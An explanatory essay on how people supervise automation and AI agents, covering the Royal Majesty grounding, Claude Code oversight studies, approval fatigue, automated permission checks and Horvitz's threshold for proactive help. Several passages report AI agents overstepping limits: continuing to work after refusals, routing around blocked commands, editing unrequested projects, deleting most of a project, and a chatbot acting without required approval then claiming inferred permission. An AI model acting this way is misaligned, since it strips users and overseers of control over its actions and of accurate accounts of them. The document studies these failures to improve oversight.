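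Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. It would have to give each agent one level, which raises the old objection to a single scale. The bookkeeper is close to an observer for payments of 40 euros, an approver for payments of 640, and often an operator when a supplier disputes something. A certificate could correctly place her assistant at the observer level, but a buyer would learn very little from it about how she works with the assistant.

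Most people start with whatever role the default settings give them. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, its programming agent Claude Code required users to approve each action unless they changed the settings, so beginners started with close control. Anthropic later announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that it had made a mode with less manual review the default on several plans. New users may now start with a degree of delegation that earlier users had to choose.

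### Why supervising is hard

When a person hands a task to an automated system, their job changes from doing it to watching the system do it. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) calls this a potentially problematic design choice, especially when others still hold the person watching responsible for the result.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why it is hard to supervise automation and take over from it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate as much as they can, then leave operators with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. One is watching for rare faults, which people do badly because they can't stay attentive to a screen where almost nothing happens. Another is taking over when something unusual goes wrong, which requires more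 skill than normal running even though operators now get less practice. They get even less as the automation improves, so Bainbridge argued that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

People who watch a task being done also understand the situation less well than people who do it themselves. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made route decisions for car journeys with help from a computer that had different amounts of control, and then had to decide without it. Full automation left them less aware of the situation and slower to decide after the computer failed. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively working things out to passively receiving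 information. If so, displaying more information won't fully solve the problem.

People supervising a machine can also misunderstand what it is doing. In a mode error, someone acts correctly for one setting of a device while it is in another, as when a driver presses the accelerator believing the car is in drive when it is in reverse. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots and flight computers, showed that automation makes these errors more likely because a modern system has many modes and can switch between them without an immediate command from anyone. People then have to notice changes they didn't make. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant loses its connection to the bank and switches to yesterday's balances. The figures on her screen will look normal, so she may approve a payment that the account can't cover.

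### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and See use as an example of overtrust, shows these problems together. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket Island the following night, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the accident to a loose cable.

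About 52 minutes after departure, the cable came away from the ship's GPS antenna. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and compass heading. The estimates did not account for the wind and current that were pushing the ship west. The receiver chirped for one second and then continuously displayed "SOL", meaning it had no valid satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning. The letters were very small, and the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat.

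The receiver, made by a different company from the autopilot, marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check that mark. The two manufacturers had made different assumptions about how a receiver would signal a failure. The console therefore showed nothing unusual, and the radar display kept showing the ship on its planned route on a detailed map, even though the positions were only estimates.

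The autopilot had an alarm meant to catch bad position data. It sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. But the GPS receiver was now also dead reckoning from the same speed and heading, so the two positions always agreed. The crew's manual check had a similar flaw. On the master's orders, officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS, so the chart was bound to match the screen.

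The officers believed, with reason, that they were looking at satellite positions. The system had been reliable for more than three years. When GPS reception had failed before, the map had usually jumped about and a loud alarm had sounded, so with a steady map and no alarm, reception seemed normal. The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, which gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks.

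As the ship neared land, the crew had further chances to discover the error. On the evening of 10 June, the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west. He could not see it because of the setting sun, but he accepted it as the entrance buoy because the GPS showed the ship on course. The second officer, who took over the watch, never found the next buoy but told the master that he had seen it. He later testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported high red lights, and then blue and white water ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. The depth alarm might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it on its harbour setting of zero.

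The earliest missed cue was "DR", which the receiver displayed for over 33 hours. The officers all testified that they knew what it meant but hadn't noticed it. Disregarding the missing buoy is harder to excuse, because the officer didn't need to understand the electronics to see that it wasn't there. Its absence was also evidence from outside the system, unlike the map he used to dismiss it.

At 22:20 the ship veered, and the second officer immediately switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship struck the shoal at 22:25 before the helmsman could respond. Switching to manual steering took only seconds, but nobody had seen a reason to do it for more than a day.

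The NTSB's probable cause included the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training by the cruise line, deficiencies in the bridge system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the officers misused the automation, but much of the abuse was by designers and managers ashore. The autopilot's manual contained a warning that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that never failed, and a suggestion that the overseeing also be automated in future.

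One accident can't show how often crews miss such cues, since a crew that spots "DR" in time gives investigators nothing to investigate.

### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's February 2026 study analysed usage records to see how people supervise the coding agent Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of its turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops), while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

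In Anthropic's interpretation, people change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. On this view, people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

This is plausible, but other explanations fit the same figures. Someone who gave up after losing a day's work to the agent in the first week never reaches 750 sessions. If cautious people leave sooner, auto-approval will rise with experience even if nobody changes their habits. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to rule this out.

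Users may also have learned where the settings are, and Anthropic accepts that part of the shift may reflect people adjusting a product that required manual approval by default. It also accepts that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

Corrections could have fallen overall even though interruptions rose. A person who is asked to approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once they turn off the approval prompts, interrupting is one of the few ways left to stop it. Some of the increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% may therefore replace refusals, and without a count of refusals we can't tell whether experienced users step in more often overall.

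People also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. Anthropic had its Claude model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections, the category closest to catching a mistake. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An interruption rate of 9% also means that 91% of turns ran without one. Whether users were right to leave those turns alone depends on whether the turns were sound, which the rate doesn't measure.

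Anthropic reports that among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 from August to December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, by Claude's own classification. Anthropic presents this fall as a good sign, but presents more interruptions among customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both could be right, since the groups and measures differ, but then a change in the number of interventions can't show by itself how well people are supervising.

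Claude Code also contributed to its own supervision by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. These questions help a person who isn't watching closely, but an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask them, much as the *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm stayed silent. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

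The study supports the claim that experienced users supervise differently, but it doesn't show that they supervise as effectively as newer users. Testing that would require planting errors and counting how many each group caught before the errors did harm. The results may also not apply to other kinds of work. Anthropic notes that people can test software before releasing it, while in some fields checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it. The bookkeeper, for example, can't test a payment to find out whether the supplier was owed it.

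### What a person needs to take a task back

People need to see the state of a system to take over from it in time. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard for human factors, in its chapter *Automation*, requires automation to inform users of its mode, intent, function and output, and of any failure or degradation. The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* displayed its failure in tiny letters in another room. After the accident, the NTSB called for critical alarms that continue until somebody silences them, and for bridge systems that compare independent sources of position.

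They also need time. The master had about five minutes after the ship veered, and it wasn't enough. A payment queue with a day's delay would give the bookkeeper far longer.

A stop control has to leave the work in a state that someone can take over. Feng and colleagues require an off-switch even for the most autonomous agents, but list as an open question what should happen after someone uses it. If the bookkeeper stops her assistant after it has paid an invoice but before it has marked the invoice as paid, the firm may pay twice. A good stop control would finish or reverse that step and show her how far the assistant had got.

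People need a way to undo what the system has already done. In Anthropic's sample of actions by agents that customers had built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure comes from Claude's own classifications. Even at that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take four a day that can't be reversed.

Finally, people need to be able to do the work themselves. The bookkeeper could process ten invoices a month by hand, without first looking at the assistant's results. This would keep her in practice and give her an independent check on the assistant's accuracy. It would also use up some of the time the firm bought the assistant to save, which is probably why such arrangements are hard to keep up.

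Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring or credit assessment, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

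Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Article 14 mostly avoids that problem because it requires that people be able to intervene, rather than that they follow a particular routine. It does, however, require two people to verify matches from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. The article is weaker on keeping people in practice. A separate article obliges organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but trained people can still lose the skill if they don't use it. The bookkeeper's assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so whether she has a working stop button will depend on the company that made the assistant and on how her employer has set it up.

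## Approving actions one at a time

When the bookkeeper's automated assistant tries to pay the printing firm 640 euros, an approval prompt appears and the assistant has to wait for her click. Every payment over 500 euros needs her approval, so she seems to control those payments.

A user's click on an approval prompt gives them control only if the prompt accurately shows what the action will do and the user pays attention to it and understands it. Refusing must also stop what the user objects to, without being so burdensome that the user never does it. Researchers have evidence on each of these conditions, mostly from programmers, whose coding agents show permission prompts far more often than an invoice assistant would.

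### What the prompt leaves out

A coding agent works largely by running typed commands, and its approval prompts usually show the text of the command rather than its effect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm and the rest flaws that could lead to it. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290. Someone who approves a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, allows everything the script contains. Reading the prompt carefully doesn't help, because it looks the same whether the script installs a program or deletes a folder.

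People rarely report the deletions they prevented, so this collection can't show how often prompts work. Wrong approvals matter because they can't always be undone. Among the cases where it was clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

A prompt can also describe an action accurately and still leave out what makes it wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

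Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four prompts. The first briefly described the action, and the second added exact details such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, a new design, contained the same facts as the log but put the relevant ones together in a statement above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent would now send it to the auditor.

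| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but this is much less certain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that stating it cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with this design, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long to decide as with the plainest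 prompt. Half the requests they saw were also bad, which would make anyone more careful. The bookkeeper might see one bad request in a thousand, and she could easily stop reading the consequence statement too.

The statement also gives people something new to rely on. If the software that traces the file's origins makes a mistake, the mistake will appear in the prompt as a fact. Hossain and colleagues therefore want every statement to link to the records it is based on.

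### Understanding and attention

Programmers admit they don't read every prompt closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who build software with AI agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. Most said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider access (77%), and at requests they didn't expect (64%). This is a reasonable way to ration attention, but it only works if the prompt shows which requests are risky, and the prompt for `setup.py` doesn't.

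These self-reports are probably flattering. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents were doing, but in the interviews, where people answered in their own words, almost half said they understood only partly or not at all.

About a third of the respondents said they had become less careful with requests over time. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention to prompts as they accumulate. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" as the agent kept asking for similar ones.

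Usage records seem to fit this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Neither figure shows on its own that people had stopped reading the prompts. If 97% of the commands were harmless and useful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them, and Anthropic thinks most were probably routine.

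Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests, so they are clearly willing to say no to the agent. But they may reject a plan for reasons other than safety. If the bookkeeper's assistant proposes to write to late suppliers in order of size, and she wants alphabetical order, she will reject a plan that would have done no harm. To test whether people catch harmful actions, researchers have to include some deliberately.

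### A planted command

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts, in a study with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

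About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, but the drop is consistent with approval fatigue.

Fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor result, though, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. If everyone had stayed as alert as the early group, the overall refusal rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. A fresh reviewer will also approve a dangerous command if they can't see the danger or don't much care what happens to a test environment.

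Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone stopped 89.0%, so having a person review every command added only about half a percentage point. The testers were also bad at catching the check's mistakes, refusing only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

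These figures may not apply to people at work. The testers were working with unfamiliar code, and losing a file would have had no consequences for them. Someone who has worked on a project for a year can recognise a wrong command because they know what is in the folder. Each tester also had only one planted command to catch, so those who caught it may have been lucky rather than careful.

The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. To judge the check fairly, we would also need to know how often it blocks harmless commands in the same setting. Anthropic also used the study to support a change to its own product. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* reported the figures as news, which isn't independent confirmation.

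Anthropic compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the people who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. Another weakness is that an AI model graded the harm.

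People can do much better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or refuse 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. The prompts described every action in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages, and people refused about 60% of these. This suggests that understanding the prompts matters a lot, although the two studies differ in too many ways for a close comparison. Some approvals of these seven actions may not have been mistakes. People most often approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight (88%), which many travellers would welcome.

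### What a refusal achieves

If the bookkeeper refuses a payment, the money stays where it is. But when an agent is working on a larger task, a refusal may block only one way of finishing it. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while fixing a fault with a coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer couldn't tell whether it was still within the limits.

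When a user refuses an action, the agent may look for another way to do the job. Often the user wants it to, so carrying on isn't always a breach. But someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may be ruling out only that file, or anything that needs their password. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to let people say which. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar weakness in rules that block particular commands, because an agent that can't use the usual command for deleting a file can often delete it with another.

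Approving each action also takes time, and the agent has to wait while the user decides. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Many people avoid this by changing their settings. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

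Frequent prompts can therefore protect people less than a few would. In the reports of file damage and related flaws, automatic approval was a factor in 80 cases, more than twice as many as uninformative prompts. One user turned off delete protection so an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Some products also ask for approval less often than their settings suggest. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With a permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and when questioned it claimed to have inferred permission from the request. In Claude Cowork, an agent that works on a user's own files, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder during the session in which the user had granted it. These products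 change quickly, so the details may be out of date. An email draft does little harm in itself, but users who believe that every action needs their approval have no reason to check for actions taken without it.

### When asking more often makes things worse

If attention runs out, each unnecessary prompt uses up some that a later one may need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. An automated guard gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score and refers those at or above a threshold to a person. Up to a certain number of reviews, *C*, the person catches every dangerous action. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. At review number *n*, the chance is:

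max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

If *C* is 25, the person has a 100% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 25th review, a 50% chance at the 50th, and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

Setting the threshold now involves a trade-off, because a guard that refers too few actions lets dangerous ones through itself, while one that refers too many sends them to a person who is no longer reading. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best setting referred 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when the guard referred everything. With a capacity of 50, the best setting referred 72% of the actions and let through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% when the guard referred everything.

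Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that the reviewers are simulated. The actions came from one small set, weighted towards hard cases, and Turan alone decided which ones counted as dangerous. When an AI model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately. In the fatigue model, reviewers don't recover during breaks, and dull requests tire them as much as alarming ones.

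The model's most important assumption is that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Anthropic's testers were far from perfect. If people catch only 17% of dangerous commands at their best, showing them fewer prompts won't help much, and a clearer prompt or a better guard would probably help more. The drop from 17% to 5% supports the model's general idea that prompts use up attention, but not its exact curve, which Turan proposes to measure in a study with real reviewers.

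### Automated review becomes the default

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having software approve most actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated check in March as a trial for some customers, and the company opened it to all Claude Code users in July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, though people who had already chosen a different default could keep theirs. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on those plans would start using it by default the following week, extending automated review well beyond programming.

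The Decoder's report on the March launch, *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*, listed actions that the check blocked by default, including mass deletions in cloud storage, changes to live systems and sending sensitive data elsewhere. The check allowed work on files in the project's own folder. It could mistakenly let a risky action through or block a harmless one.

When the check blocks something, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the ordinary approval prompts return. Users can also choose manual mode, where the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

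People still have a part in this arrangement, but they now see mainly the doubtful cases. Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that this makes them more careful, even though a rare prompt stands out. In one of the other groups, of 44 people, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. People then approved those seven 46% of the time. For some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, Anthropic doesn't let users give approval through a prompt. The check is designed never to approve these actions, so a user who wants one has to switch modes or run the command personally.

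Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible, because someone who sets aside an hour for one important change can review it much more carefully than a tester on the fiftieth prompt. But the experiment suggests that setting aside time isn't enough, since most testers approved the dangerous command even when they were fresh. The advice will work best for people who know the system well, but those people will get less practice at reviewing if the software handles everything else.

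### Approving plans, rules and results

People can also approve a plan for the whole task before it starts, a standing rule about a kind of action, or the result once the task is finished.

| What the person approves | When | What they can judge | What can get past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | Before the work starts | Whether the approach suits them | Steps the plan left out, or that the agent carries out differently |
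| An action | Just before it happens | Whether this step is right, if the prompt shows its effect | Harm that depends on earlier steps, and anything they approve without reading |
| A standing rule | Before they know the cases | Which kinds of action they always or never want | Cases the rule doesn't fit, and bad actions they approve when the rule says to ask |
| A result | After the work, but before it takes effect | What has changed | Anything the system can't hold back, and changes lost in a long list |

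People see a plan once, in ordinary language, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't done the task yet. This may be why people reject so many plans. But nobody in these studies planted a dangerous plan to test whether people would notice it, and approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues about an agent that had permission to work in all the projects in a shared workspace. The programmer asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well.

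Standing rules could reduce approval fatigue, because people decide once instead of every time, but when Yan tested them with a group of 35, most decisions still came back as prompts. Before the simulated day began, each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

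The people who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for those asked to approve every action, but they blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60%. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, people approved 133 when the assistant asked, and "allow" rules let through only 15. Yan's experiment can't show why they approved so many, but writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already done the checking. They reported feeling in control, and their ratings didn't differ reliably from those of the other groups.

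This result calls for some caution because it comes from one scripted day with nothing at stake, and Yan recruited part of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, although the people recruited at first showed a similar pattern. With only four broad categories, "ask" was also often a reasonable choice. For example, "never spend money" would have stopped the airport ride that the user wanted. No task that day required reading private information, so "never" would not have blocked anything there, but 23 of the 35 still chose "ask" because they could not have known this in advance.

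Yan suggests that a system could learn narrower rules from what people approve, for example by offering to allow messages to a recipient they have approved several times. Asking the user to confirm the rule matters because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. The bookkeeper may have approved the printing firm's bills forty times because she was busy, rather than because she trusts the firm.

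With the last approach, the agent does the work first and the person approves the result. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes as a draft until the user accepts or discards them. The agent can run most commands without asking, and at the end the user sees which files it has added, changed or deleted. The system still asks the user before actions that can't be undone, such as letting the agent read a secret file.

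YoloFS also shows the agent what each command changed. In 11 tests where commands had hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the draft, where a user could still have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less.

Reviewing the results of several actions together before accepting them addresses the problem of prompts that show a command instead of its effect. Reviewers still need to pay attention, because people can also accept a list of four hundred changed files without reading it, and the tests don't show how many bad changes people would catch. But seeing the results together can reveal mistakes that separate prompts would hide. If an automated assistant holds a bookkeeper's payments in a queue until Friday, she can see two payments of 640 euros to the same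 printing firm on one page. If she had been prompted about one on Tuesday and the other on Thursday, she might well have approved both.

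## When the system makes the first move

Approval prompts usually interrupt work that the person has already handed over. The bookkeeper's assistant can also raise a new matter itself, as it did on the Tuesday when it messaged her that the printing firm's bill was higher than usual. Initiative is the choice of what to deal with and when. People make that choice when they direct a system or delegate to it, but a proactive system makes it for them. The bookkeeper may then hear about a problem she wouldn't have known to ask about, or she may be interrupted for nothing and lose her place in a column of figures.

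In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) object that people use "proactive" both for simple reminders and for systems that anticipate a user's goals and act on them. A reminder that the bookkeeper sets for nine on Monday involves no initiative by the assistant, because she chose the subject and the time. The case is less clear if she tells it to warn her whenever a supplier's bank details change, because she chose the subject but the assistant determines the time. *Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026) adds that predicting a need isn't enough, so an assistant that correctly forecasts a cash shortage on Friday but does nothing about it has taken no initiative.

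### Four kinds of first move

| First move | With a bill that looks too high | If the bookkeeper ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | The assistant tells her that the bill is 80 euros above the order | Nothing changes |
| Suggest | It adds that she could query the bill with the firm | Nothing changes |
| Ask leave to act | It offers to send the query for her | No query goes out |
| Act and report | It sends the query and tells her afterwards | The query stands |

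A suggestion and a request for permission can look alike on the screen. If she agrees with a suggestion, she still has to write to the firm herself, while a "yes" to a request authorises the assistant to write. The bigger difference is that the fourth move, in the last row, is the only one that changes anything while she is away from her desk.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale with three levels: prepare, suggest and execute. "Prepare" means gathering material without showing it to the user. This disturbs nobody, but an assistant could read the bookkeeper's correspondence for weeks to prepare help that it never offers.

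Acting unasked is different from acting without authority. If the firm's owner lets the assistant query any difference above five euros, a query it sends at midnight is unasked but authorised. If the bookkeeper tells it to settle the printing firm's bill and it pays 640 euros without the approval she requires, it exceeds its authority even though she asked for the work. Even a notification that changes nothing can exceed its authority, for example if the assistant may read only invoices but searches her private messages and warns her about a quarrel with a supplier.

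### Horvitz's threshold

Two years after Shneiderman and Maes debated direct manipulation and software agents, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz proposed combining the two approaches. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a program that helped people arrange meetings. LookOut examined an email and estimated how likely the reader was to want to schedule something. It could then do nothing, offer help or go ahead with the scheduling. It waited longer after a long message, to give the person time to read it. LookOut was mixed-initiative because the user could also open the calendar without waiting for it.

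Knowing how likely a user is to have a particular goal isn't enough to decide whether to act, because unwanted help may do more harm than wanted help does good. Horvitz therefore compared the expected value of acting with that of not acting. Course slides from the University of British Columbia set out four possible outcomes, each with a value to the user, based on whether the system acts and whether the user has the goal.

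Let *B* be how much better off the user is if the system acts when they want help. Let *C* be how much worse off they are if it acts when they don't. Both are measured against the system doing nothing in the same situation. If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, the average gain from acting is:

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

Acting is worthwhile when this is above zero, so *pB* must exceed (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore:

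*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If unwanted help does as much harm as wanted help does good, the system should act only when *p*, the probability that the user wants help, is above 0.5. If the harm is nine times as large as the good, *p* has to be above 0.9.

The system can also ask before it acts. Suppose the assistant could write to the printing firm about a wrong quantity. If the bookkeeper wants the letter sent, it is worth +4 to her. If she has already sorted the matter out by phone, the letter confuses the firm and she has to apologise, which is worth −6. Doing nothing is worth 0. Asking first lowers the value by 1 because she has to stop and answer, so it is worth +3 if she wants the letter and −1 if she doesn't.

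| Probability that she wants the letter | Average value of acting | Average value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −5.0 | −0.6 | Do nothing |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | +1.0 | Ask |
| 0.7 | +1.0 | +1.8 | Ask |
| 0.9 | +3.0 | +2.6 | Act |

Asking is better than doing nothing when 3*p* − (1 − *p*) is above zero, which means *p* is above 0.25. If the assistant couldn't ask, it should write the letter whenever *p* is above 6/(4 + 6), or 0.6. When it can ask, writing the letter is better than asking only if 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) exceeds 3*p* − (1 − *p*), which means *p* is above about 0.83. At a probability of 0.7, writing the letter would be better than doing nothing, but the assistant should still ask.

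These values can change with the situation. In Horvitz's account, the penalty for unwanted action can depend on where the user's attention is and how much of the screen the system takes up. If the bookkeeper is on the phone, the penalty for an unwanted question might be 3 instead of 1. Asking then beats silence only above 0.5, so the assistant would interrupt her less readily, as one would hope. But acting now beats asking above 0.75 instead of 0.83. The assistant would therefore write more letters without asking when a question would disturb her more, unless the designer also raises the penalty for a wrong letter that she is too busy to notice.

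A high probability that the user would approve an action also doesn't give the system permission to take it. If the bookkeeper has told the assistant not to write to anyone without her approval, a 99% chance that she would approve this letter doesn't count as approval. The system should first rule out actions it isn't allowed to take, then apply the calculation only to the rest.

### What the calculation leaves out

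The calculation treats each occasion separately. At a probability of 0.3, asking gains 0.2 on average, so it looks worth doing every time. But if the system asks ten such questions in a day, about seven will be unwanted. If these irritate the bookkeeper enough to double the harm from each one, from 1 to 2, asking loses 0.5 on average. She may also stop reading the questions, as people do with approval prompts.

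Microsoft's Office Assistant is the best-known case of automated help that became less useful with repetition. Horvitz's group began researching automated help in 1993 with the Lumiere project, and a derivative of it shipped as the Office Assistant in Office 97. Many people remember it as an animated paperclip that detected when they were starting a letter and offered to help. The first offer could be useful because it showed newcomers a feature they hadn't known about. By the fiftieth letter, they knew about the feature and had decided whether they wanted it, so correctly detecting a letter was no longer a reason to interrupt. Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in 2001 and later removed it.

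On his *Lumiere Project* page, Horvitz mentions usability studies that tested the Assistant's performance and people's reactions to different versions. Usability sessions tend to be short, so they are good at capturing someone's response to a first offer but bad at capturing irritation that builds over months. The Assistant's unpopularity shows why the benefit of an offer can't be a fixed number, but it doesn't refute Horvitz's calculation, since the product only derived from the research.

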